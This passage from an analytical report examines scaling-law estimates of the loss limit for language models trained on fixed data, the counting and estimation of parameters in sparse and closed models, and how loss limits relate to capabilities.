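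Extrapolating to an infinitely large model lowers the predicted loss only slightly. Going from 0.3 billion to 1.4 billion parameters lowers it by 0.135, and going from 1.4 billion to infinity lowers it by another 0.035. This makes the estimate much safer than most estimates of an asymptote. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is already close to the limit because the exponent is about 1, so each doubling of model size halves the remaining gap. With Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, each doubling would remove only about a fifth of the gap.

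Still, the curve has three adjustable constants and only four points to fit. It fits them almost perfectly, but nearly any sensible curve with three constants would, so other tests are more informative.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds, which change the model's starting parameters and the order of the text, their estimate of the limit changed by at most 0.02. Individual runs of the 300-million-parameter model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

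Their largest model was also a problem. It had only 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24, so it differed in shape as well as size. For the conference version of the paper, they trained two deeper models, with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, and compared the results with the curve they had already fitted. The curve was off by 0.005 for the first and 0.008 for the second.

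An example shows why this test is worth the trouble. Suppose the true exponent were 0.7 instead of 1.02. The best curve with that exponent passes within about 0.01 of the four points in the table, which is not much more than the noise between runs, and its limit is 3.37 instead of 3.43. The four original sizes could not firmly rule it out. But it predicts a loss of 3.417 for the 3.2-billion-parameter model, where the published curve predicts 3.445 and was off by only 0.008. The larger model therefore counts strongly against the lower limit. (This is a fresh calculation that uses points on the published curve in place of the original measurements.)

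Kim and colleagues estimated limits for 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens in the same way and again found exponents close to 1. But they ran the checks on seeds and larger models only at 200 million tokens. They advise taking the asymptotes "with a grain of salt" and treating them as rough estimates.

### Each recipe has its own limit

3.43 is the limit only for one model with this design and this way of training. These experiments also found several ways to get below it with the same 200 million tokens.

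One method is ensembling, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. Here the members differ only in their random seeds. The gap to the ensemble's own limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of members. For members with 300 million parameters, the limit was 3.34.

That figure used the settings that were best for a single model. Training the ensemble's members for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27. These members overfit, and each has a higher loss alone, about 3.71 instead of 3.58. The usual explanation, from a theoretical paper by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that text contains several clues to the same answer and one model tends to rely on only some of them. Separately trained members pick up different clues. Kim and colleagues found that training ten members together as one system improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single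 model, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more parameters.

Finally, the models in the ensemble can also be made larger. Kim and colleagues estimated the limit for an infinite ensemble at each of their four model sizes, then fitted a second curve through those limits. Its asymptote was 3.17.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | What grows without limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | Nothing, because larger models get worse | 3.75 |
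| Tuned weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300M models | Number of members | 3.34 |
| Same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | Number of members | 3.27 |
| Same, with larger members | Number and size of members | 3.17 |
| One 300M model distilled from eight | Nothing | 3.36 |

The first and last rows are measured losses, and the others are extrapolations. The estimate of 3.17 is the least certain because it is an asymptote fitted to other asymptotes.

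The last row is the clearest evidence that 3.43 is not a limit set by the text itself. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Here the teacher was an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, and the ensemble's loss was 3.32. Kim and colleagues had its members generate text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on nine parts of this text to one part of the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, lower than the 3.43 projected for an infinitely large model, and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of the student's size.

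The teacher was trained on only the same 200 million tokens, so it added no outside information. Even a single model with a loss of 3.71 could produce a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44, provided the student also trained on the original text. Without that text, the student's loss was 4.07.

This makes it hard to say what "the limit for fixed data" means. A forecaster who means the best loss that any method could extract from the text has no curve to extrapolate, because nobody can list all the methods. It is more practical to name a recipe and give its limit. Comparing the limits of different recipes then gives some idea of how far future methods might move the limit. In these experiments, ensembling lowered it by 0.26, more than seven times as much as the loss would fall if the 1.4-billion-parameter model were made infinitely large.

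### Converting loss into data

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues also estimated how many unique tokens the standard recipe would need to match each limit. It would need 2.29 times as many, or about 460 million, to match 3.43, and 5.17 times as many, or about a billion, to match 3.17. Both figures are within the range they measured, since they had trained standard models on up to 1.6 billion tokens. Much of the benefit also appeared without any extrapolation in model size. Their best single model did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as it would with 3.75 times the data.

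They then fitted a curve to each recipe's best losses at the four corpus sizes:

L∞(U) = E + B/U^b

The three curves had similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, and similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the exponents and floors are the same, each recipe's advantage is equivalent to multiplying the data by the same factor at every scale. That factor is the ratio of the two values of B, raised to the power 1/b. With a floor of 1.92 and an exponent of 0.235, the standard recipe is 1.83 above the floor at 200 million tokens and the tuned one is 1.51 above it. Their ratio is 1.21, which raised to the power 1/0.235 gives about 2.3, close to the published 2.29.

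There is good theoretical reason to expect a shared floor, since any method that learns perfectly would reach the entropy of the text with unlimited data and compute. But as the corpus grows, multiplying the data by a constant factor lowers the loss by less and less. On these curves, the gap of 0.26 between the best single model and the best ensemble at 200 million tokens would shrink to about 0.02 at 15 trillion. If the curves hold, the choice of recipe affects the limiting loss much less at commercial scale than in the experiments.

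### Why scarce data hurts large models more

The Chinchilla formula adds the loss from limited model size to the loss from limited data, so cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million would raise the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. Xu and colleagues doubted this, because a very small model can't make full use of even 100 million tokens. Removing the other 300 million should therefore barely raise its loss, while a large model's loss would rise a lot.

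They tested it with a grid of 20 models: five sizes from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on four corpora of 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. They chose the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay separately for each model, though at 300 million tokens they saved effort by trying only the settings that had worked best at 200 million and 400 million. Having less text did raise the loss more for larger models. On the curve they fitted, having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raises the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same 20 models, gives an increase of 0.35 for both.

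Their alternative, the SoftQ law, combines the two shortages before converting them into loss:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The formula comes from the idea that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, a few useful all the time and most only rarely. A model learns the most useful ones first. Its size and its training text both limit how many it can learn, and whichever is scarcer matters most. The constant ρ controls how sharply one limit takes over from the other. The formula has five constants, the same number as Chinchilla's. When ρ is 1, it becomes an earlier formula, the Quanta law.

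Fitted to all 20 models, with N and U both in billions, it reads:

L(N, U) = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

The largest model has 1.44 billion parameters and was trained on 0.1 billion unique tokens. Its size part is 29.4 and its data part is 459.8. Their sum, 489.2, raised to the power 0.179 is 3.03, and adding 0.306 gives 3.34, which matches the measured loss. The data part is far larger than the size part, so making this model bigger would help very little.

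Xu and colleagues compared SoftQ with three other formulas in three ways. They fitted each formula to all 20 models. They also fitted it only to models trained on up to 300 million tokens and used that fit to predict the five trained on 400 million. They then fitted it to the 16 tuned models that Kim and colleagues had trained. The table gives the root-mean-square error in nats.

| Formula | All 20 models | Predicting the 400M-token models | Kim and colleagues' 16 models |
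|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ was clearly the best in every test, with errors about as small as the noise between runs. The Chinchilla formula erred in the expected way. For models trained on 400 million tokens, it predicted a loss 0.06 too low for the smallest model and slightly too high for the two largest.

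SoftQ also helps explain the steep exponent of 1.02 that Kim and colleagues measured directly. When the text is fixed and the model is already large, SoftQ's gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/N^ρ. The fitted ρ is 0.80 for Xu and colleagues' models and 1.45 for Kim and colleagues', on either side of 1.02. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 comes mostly from models that had plenty of text for their size, so a forecaster shouldn't use it to estimate how fast large models approach the limit when text is scarce.

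The choice of formula makes a small difference to the limit at 200 million tokens. SoftQ, fitted to Kim and colleagues' models, gives a limit between 3.46 and 3.48, depending on whether we use the more exact corpus size of 209 million tokens or round it to 200 million. Their own curve gives 3.43. The difference of 0.03 to 0.05 is larger than the variation between seeds but small enough for most purposes.

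### Formulas in which infinite size is not the best case

Some researchers use formulas that don't have a useful limit as models grow. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add together three sources of difficulty:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here T counts all the training examples a model processes and D counts only the unique ones. The first term is for models that are too small and the second is for too little training. The third is for overfitting, and it grows with the size of the model. The loss is then

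L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With the data fixed and unlimited training, the loss falls as the model grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. Setting the slope to zero puts the minimum at the size where

N^(α+γ) = (α × a × D^δ)/(γ × c)

so the best size grows with the amount of data. Beyond it, the formula has the loss climb all the way to L₀. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is 10.8, the loss of a model that guesses at random. In this formula an infinitely large model is therefore the worst possible choice, and the capability limit is the loss at the minimum.

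This method is a serious alternative: when Bryant and Liu tested it on image classifiers, a physics simulation and language models, it made the best predictions in 16 of 18 tests on models trained with more compute or more data than the models used for fitting. In one experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best network had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones overfitted.

But Bryant and Liu assume one training recipe for each fit, and they note that the constants depend on the recipe, including its regularization. Their formula describes what happens when a developer makes models larger without changing how it trains them. Kim and colleagues saw the same upturn with the usual weight decay, but it disappeared when they raised weight decay along with size. There is no sign of it returning in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Nobody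 knows whether tuning can prevent the upturn at every size, so a forecaster who takes size to infinity is assuming that it can.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, have a different difficulty. Their version of the Chinchilla formula, like that of Muennighoff and colleagues, puts a ceiling on how much fresh text repetition can be worth. They fitted it to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on as many as 30 billion unique tokens. The ceiling, as a multiple of the original corpus, is

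R* = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

Larger models get less from repetition at the same number of tokens per parameter. But with a fixed corpus, a larger model has fewer tokens per parameter, which raises the ceiling. The two effects almost cancel, leaving R* proportional to N^0.01. The confidence intervals on the two exponents are far too wide to show whether the net exponent is positive or negative.

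For an infinitely large model, the limit depends on the sign of the exponent. If the exponent is even slightly positive, unlimited repetition is as useful as unlimited fresh text, and the limit for 200 million tokens is the irreducible loss, 1.35, whereas with a slightly negative exponent repetition doesn't help and the limit is 5.4. Both limits are new calculations from the published constants. Qin and colleagues designed the formula to advise developers on how many epochs to use for models of ordinary size, and it can work well for that even though it has no usable limit.

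### From 400 million tokens to 15 trillion

A forecaster usually cares about a body of text like the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3, and would naturally take a curve for the limit at small U and extend it. The SoftQ formula gives such a curve once N goes to infinity:

L∞(U) = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

U is in billions of tokens, so 15 trillion tokens means U = 15,000. Then U^0.125 is about 3.33, which makes the second term 0.68 and the limit 0.98 nats.

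The data curve that Kim and colleagues fitted puts the limit at 15 trillion tokens much higher, between 1.99 and 2.07. This range comes from the ranges they report for the curve's exponent and floor, with the missing constant set so that the curve passes through a loss of 3.43 at 200 million tokens. A model with a loss of 0.98 would be, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 7.4 for a loss of 2.0.

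Neither paper proposes this extrapolation. Xu and colleagues use their curve only to compare training methods at a few hundred million tokens, and Kim and colleagues use theirs mainly to ask whether their recipes' advantages would last. The calculation is worth doing because a forecaster could easily trust either curve, since each comes from careful work and fits its data very well.

Part of the difference may come from the units, because loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. Xu and colleagues used GPT-2's tokenizer, and Kim and colleagues may have used another. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 200 million unique tokens of DCLM text, the fitted losses are 3.10 in one study and 3.47 in the other. The studies also differ in architecture and learning rate schedule, which could account for some of that gap. But a gap of about a tenth at the same scale is too small to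 explain the difference between 0.98 and 2.0.

Xu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with infinite-size curves for all four formulas in their test, each fitted to the same 20 models with the same tokenizer. The table extends these curves, and curves from other fits, to 15 trillion tokens.

| Formula | Models used in the fit | Limit at 400 million tokens | Limit at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
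| SoftQ | Xu and colleagues' 20 | 2.83 | 0.98 |
| Quanta | Xu and colleagues' 20 | 2.86 | 0.98 |
| Chinchilla | Xu and colleagues' 20 | 2.81 | 2.14 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Xu and colleagues' 20 | 2.87 | 2.15 |
| SoftQ | The 15 with up to 300 million tokens | 2.82 | 0.85 |
| SoftQ | Kim and colleagues' 16 | 3.24 | 2.45 |
| Kim and colleagues' data curve | Kim and colleagues' 16 | 3.20 | 2.0 |

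(The limits in the table are fresh calculations from the published constants.)

The first four rows agree to within 0.06 nats at 400 million tokens, but at 15 trillion they fall into two groups more than a nat apart. The experiments cover a fourfold range of data, over which a steep curve with a high floor looks almost the same as a shallow curve with a low one. The extrapolation goes another 37,500-fold beyond that range.

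Even SoftQ, the formula that did best in every test, gives 0.98 when fitted to one set of models and 2.45 when fitted to the other. Its estimate of the irreducible loss is 0.306 with all 20 models, practically zero without the five that had 400 million tokens, and 2.436 with Kim and colleagues' models. The fit with the practically zero estimate predicted the 400-million-token models with a typical error of only 0.006. Language can't have an irreducible loss of zero, so a formula can predict the next step extremely well and still be badly wrong about where the curve ends.

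Kim and colleagues' models were trained on a wider range of data, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and both formulas fitted to them give limits of 2.0 or more. This is a weak reason to doubt the figures near 1, because the range is still only eightfold. Qin and colleagues' models cover a much wider range, and their formula gives a limit between 1.35 and 1.38 at 15 trillion tokens, whether or not repeating data is assumed to help. However, they used different text, and the 95 percent interval for their irreducible loss alone runs from 1.0 to 1.6.

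The procedure gives a trustworthy limit, to within roughly 0.05 for a stated recipe, for the text in the experiment, but not yet for the text that leading developers use. For that text, the limits from Chinchilla-style fits to much larger runs are a better starting point, even though those fits come from single-epoch training and probably misestimate how size and data interact. A forecaster should fit at least one formula that adds the two shortages and one that combines them, and report both results, giving the forecast as a range if they differ by a nat.

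Running the experiment directly on 15 trillion tokens would take too much compute for now. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a model for 15 trillion tokens would need 105 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take about 7.6 × 10²⁸ operations. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for a compute-optimal model trained on the whole stock of public text, and the procedure requires many such runs.

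A smaller experiment could still settle much of the disagreement. At the same ratio, a model trained on 10 billion unique tokens would have 70 billion parameters. Training it for eight epochs would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. Of the formulas fitted to Xu and colleagues' models, SoftQ gives a limit of 1.99 for that much text and the Chinchilla formula gives 2.38. The difference is about 20 times as large as the variation that Kim and colleagues found between seeds.

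## Counting the parameters of real systems

The fixed-data experiments used dense models of known size. To compare a commercial model's size with theirs, a forecaster has to decide which of its parameters to count and often has to guess how many there are.

### Sparse models have two sizes

Many of the largest models in 2026 use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many small networks, or experts, in place of one large network, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The model has to store every expert, so it has many more total parameters than active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token.

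Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. It has 2.8 trillion of them and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active parameter count as 104 billion, less than 4 percent of the total. Developers can also raise the total without raising the active count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. Its developers increased the number of experts to 256, from 192 in its predecessor, but kept the active count at 33 billion.

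Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, because inactive experts perform no computation. Using Kimi K3's total parameter count as N in C ≈ 6ND would overestimate its training compute 27-fold.

The right count for predicting loss is less obvious. With the replication's constants, the Chinchilla formula gives Kimi K3 a size term of 0.071 nats if N is the active parameter count and 0.023 if it is the total. The difference is nearly twice the gap that the same constants predict between Gopher and Chinchilla. These figures and the other conversions below were calculated for this report. Neither size term is reliable, since DeepMind fitted the formula to dense models.

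Experiments with sparse models suggest that the total and active parameter counts both matter. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) held the total constant and varied the active count by making the experts larger and fewer. Loss approximately followed a power law in the active count as long as the active share was small. The paper's final formula uses both counts and the number of training tokens.

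*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives the total more weight. Loss fell as a power law in total parameters, but models with similar totals could have quite different losses. Adding sparsity, s, the number of experts divided by the number used per token, brought the variance explained to 98.3 percent when combined with the total and 94.4 percent when combined with the active count. The preferred fit also includes the number of experts, n:

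L ∝ N_total^−0.052 × s^0.018 × n^0.005

If a developer makes such a model ten times larger by growing each part and keeping the number of experts the same, loss falls by about 11 percent. If the developer only adds experts, s and n also rise about tenfold, and loss falls by about 6 percent, a little more than half as much.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for using the active parameter count. It derives an upper bound on a sparse model's error in which the active count determines how closely the model can approximate the truth, and the number of experts adds only a small routing term. Models with more experts can still do better than this bound guarantees, as they did in the experiments.

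This makes "unlimited size" ambiguous in a capability limit. A developer could add experts forever while keeping the active count at 104 billion, or increase both counts together. The fitted formula above sets no minimum loss, so it can't show whether the two routes end at the same loss. The simplest solution is to hold the active share constant, so that both counts grow without bound at the same rate.

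### Embedding parameters

A language model's embedding parameters are the entries in a table that converts each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. The table grows more slowly than the rest of the model, so it makes up a large part of a small model and almost none of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of their counts in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them in 2022.

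That choice explains much of the 2020 advice to favour size over data, according to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Using the models DeepMind trained for the Chinchilla study, they estimated the total from the non-embedding count, N:

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. Without embeddings, size grows tenfold, but the whole model grows only 3.5-fold. Under Chinchilla's rule, the training text also grows 3.5-fold. Compute without embeddings then appears to grow 35-fold, and size appears to grow as C^0.65 instead of C^0.50. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the embeddings' compute when they looked for the best model at each compute budget, which pushes the exponent higher still.

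Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the 2020 study, with models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. They also trained five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

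Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning rate schedule. In these experiments, matching the schedule to the length of each run raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, and if they were right it should have fallen. The models were too small to rule out a larger effect of the schedule at ordinary sizes, but the embedding count is now the better explanation.

Pearce and Song recommend counting every parameter, including embeddings. This hardly matters for a commercial model, because by their formula embeddings are only about 0.2 percent of a dense model with 100 billion parameters, but it can matter for experiments with fixed data. If the smallest model in Xu and colleagues' grid, with 72 million parameters, had the proportions of DeepMind's models, embeddings would make up a quarter of it. Leaving them out would widen the grid's range of sizes from 20-fold to about 26-fold and change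 the fitted exponents.

### Estimating sizes that developers keep secret

Embedding parameters are easy to account for because a researcher can count them, but the leading closed models are harder because their developers usually don't publish a parameter count.

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, because larger models cost more to run and produce text more slowly. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this method to GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served it at 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with $30 and no more than about 55 tokens a second for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil also modeled the cost of running GPT-4 on rented chips, and estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Outsiders generally put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, so GPT-4o would have about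 200 billion. Erdil thought this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin.

Another way to estimate a model's size is to test its factual recall. A model can't infer the year an obscure journal started, so it has to store the fact, and its parameters can hold only so many facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used closed models' scores to estimate their sizes.

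To test the method, Li predicted the size of each open model from a line fitted to the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 percent of them, and the 90 percent interval extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. The interval is wide because a five-point error in the score doubles or halves the estimated size. For sparse models, the total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variance in scores and the active parameter count explained 41 percent, so the method mainly measures total parameters.

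Refusals can distort the estimates. The estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, were 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the fall to the later versions declining to answer more often, not to smaller models. The scoring rule also affects the estimates. The first version of Li's study penalised wrong answers and, as recorded by Alan D. Thompson, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Li's revised estimate, without the penalty, is 4.7 trillion.

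*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates the size of language models from how well they complete sentences from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. For 19 dense open models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 sparse models, Nikolić gave only lower bounds. All were correct, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true total parameter count, so no standard correction would turn a bound into an estimate.

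| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, estimate if dense | Li, estimate and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) |

The lower bounds are consistent with Li's estimates, but the two methods disagree about which model is largest. For GPT-4.1, the estimates differ 18-fold.

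Li's interval implies a typical error of about a factor of two. If the true sizes of the leading models also typically differ by about a factor of two, random errors will roughly halve the slope of a line that relates capability to size. A forecaster would then conclude that size matters about half as much as it does. Both methods are also somewhat circular because they infer size from test performance, so a chart of capability against these estimates partly plots capability against itself.

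Growth rates are just as uncertain. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 was available by April 2026. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, Li's interval for GPT-5.5 is consistent with anything from a 6 percent annual decline in parameter count to a doubling every year.

### How model sizes have changed

Even when model sizes are published, the trend depends on how the forecaster groups the models. In its 2022 survey, Epoch AI found that model size doubled about every 40 months until 2018. A single trend line fitted to the models from 2018 to 2022 gives a doubling time of four months. But from 2020 there were very few models between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. Sizes doubled every eight months below that gap and showed no clear growth above it. Much of the four-month figure therefore reflects a jump to very large models, which GPT-3 may have started.

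GPT-4 was about ten times larger than GPT-3. If that growth had continued, the biggest models would have been around four times GPT-4's size by the end of 2024. Erdil's estimates were lower, at about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Demand for chatbots had risen so fast that running costs began to matter more, which encouraged overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used far more training compute than Llama 2 70B, which is the same size. Developers had also adopted the Chinchilla scaling laws and begun distilling large models into smaller ones. Reasoning models made running costs matter even more, since they may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees.

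The drop may have been smaller than Erdil thought. On Li's questions, GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o 65.4 percent, which implies GPT-4 was only about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, not nine times. Both methods have wide margins of error, so models probably shrank, but it is unclear by how much.

Model sizes then rose again. Erdil had given an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. Developers delayed larger models for a while because, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains, around the time of GPT-5 they lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving users. By 2026, Li's best estimates were 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, though the uncertainty intervals for both extend below GPT-4's size.

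Estimates for newer models are higher but less well supported, and neither of the two given here comes from a developer. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported a rumour that GPT-6 Astra would have 10 trillion parameters. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, also puts the models of 2026 at around 10 trillion total parameters, based on the memory of the hardware that runs them, and projects perhaps 240 trillion for 2028.

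The research firm Omdia, by contrast, found that frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. The starting date helps explain the low rate, because model sizes had risen more than a hundredfold in the two years before.

Open models give firmer evidence of growth, but only in total parameters. Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of 2024, was dense, so all of its 405 billion parameters were active. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters in total but only about a quarter as many active. Extrapolating from these two models predicts growth or shrinkage depending on which count is used.

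### Comparing models within one family

All this is a serious problem for a chart that plots every notable model's capability against its size. It matters much less for estimating a capability limit with training data held fixed, because researchers can do that with a controlled family of models whose sizes they know.

Restricting the chart to one developer is not enough. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed about 41 times less compute for a given score than those at the 10th. The study measured compute, not size, but a parameter count leaves out the same differences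 in data and training, as well as the number of tokens.

The gain from added size can also differ a lot between two generations of one product line. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that, on a knowledge benchmark, Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models gained 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in size, while its dense Qwen3.5 models gained 14.8. A forecaster who fitted one line to both generations would attribute some of the benefit of better data and training to size.

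In the sparse Qwen3.5 models, too, the estimated effect of size depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. The model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, scored 43.0 percent, and the one with 122 billion, 10 billion of them active, scored 38.9 percent. The score therefore rose by 8 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 18 points per tenfold increase in active ones. The dense models gained 14.8 points per tenfold increase, so the effect of size seems to be weakening if total parameters are counted but strengthening if only active ones are.

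Factual recall may be an exception. Across 100 open models released from 2023 to 2026, Li found no significant improvement over time in recall at a given size. Parameter counts might therefore be comparable across the industry for this one ability. The Qwen results are evidence against this, although that benchmark may test more than recall, and differences in post-training could explain part of the change between generations.

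A forecaster can estimate the limit from a controlled family of models without knowing the size of any commercial model. Size matters only for estimating how close a particular model already is to that limit, and even a large error in size changes that estimate little. If GPT-5.5 were dense, the replication's constants would give it a size term of 0.028 nats at 1.5 trillion parameters, the bottom of Li's interval, and 0.013 nats at 15.1 trillion, the top. The difference of 0.015 nats is less than a tenth of the spread in published estimates of the irreducible loss.

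## Turning a limit on loss into a claim about capabilities

A limit on loss does not show what a model at that limit could do. No formula converts loss into ability, and models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. To make a claim about capabilities, a forecaster needs evidence on how ability changes with loss and on what else affects ability.

### What an average leaves out

Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, most of which have little to do with the abilities a forecaster cares about. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a better model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the random variation between training runs was more than 30 times as large as that drop, so a model could gain the ability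 without any visible change in its loss.

A small change in loss can also make a big difference on a long task. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If the probability of getting each step right rises to 0.999, the loss per step falls by only 0.009 nats, but the model succeeds 37 percent of the time. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their improvement is probably less abrupt.

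Loss can also fall for uninteresting reasons, for example because a model has learned how a particular website formats its dates.

### The last sliver of loss

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the argument that scaling up language models will lead to general intelligence in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by using more compute and data.
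2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced mathematics perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
4. Models get smarter quickly enough, as their loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps but not the fourth. To show how it could fail, the essay imagines that most of the important abilities lie in the last tiny sliver of loss above the entropy of text. The sliver might be so thin that researchers would need much larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. Developers could then lower the loss for a very long time without making models noticeably smarter.

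This possibility matters most when training data is fixed. With 15 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model stays 0.03 to 0.08 nats above the irreducible loss, depending on the constants. If the important abilities require a loss within that gap, pretraining alone will not produce them, however large the model is.

Besides offering the sliver as a thought experiment, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal". They would do what small models could already do, only more reliably. They would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning.

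Part of the evidence was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper. But BERT had received extra training on each task, while GPT-3 had only some examples in its prompt. nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting did not reveal or the extra size had added very little. The essay was a draft from July 2021, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of it when it appeared that November.

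The prediction about abstract reasoning was wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was constructing the first non-sofic group. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* as one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026).

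Practical amounts of scaling and training were therefore enough to produce important abilities. How much of this progress came from lower loss is a separate question.

### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's measurements of its models' loss on its own unseen code are the best public evidence on that question. Pachocki published them to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

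| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

(The perplexities are fresh calculations.)

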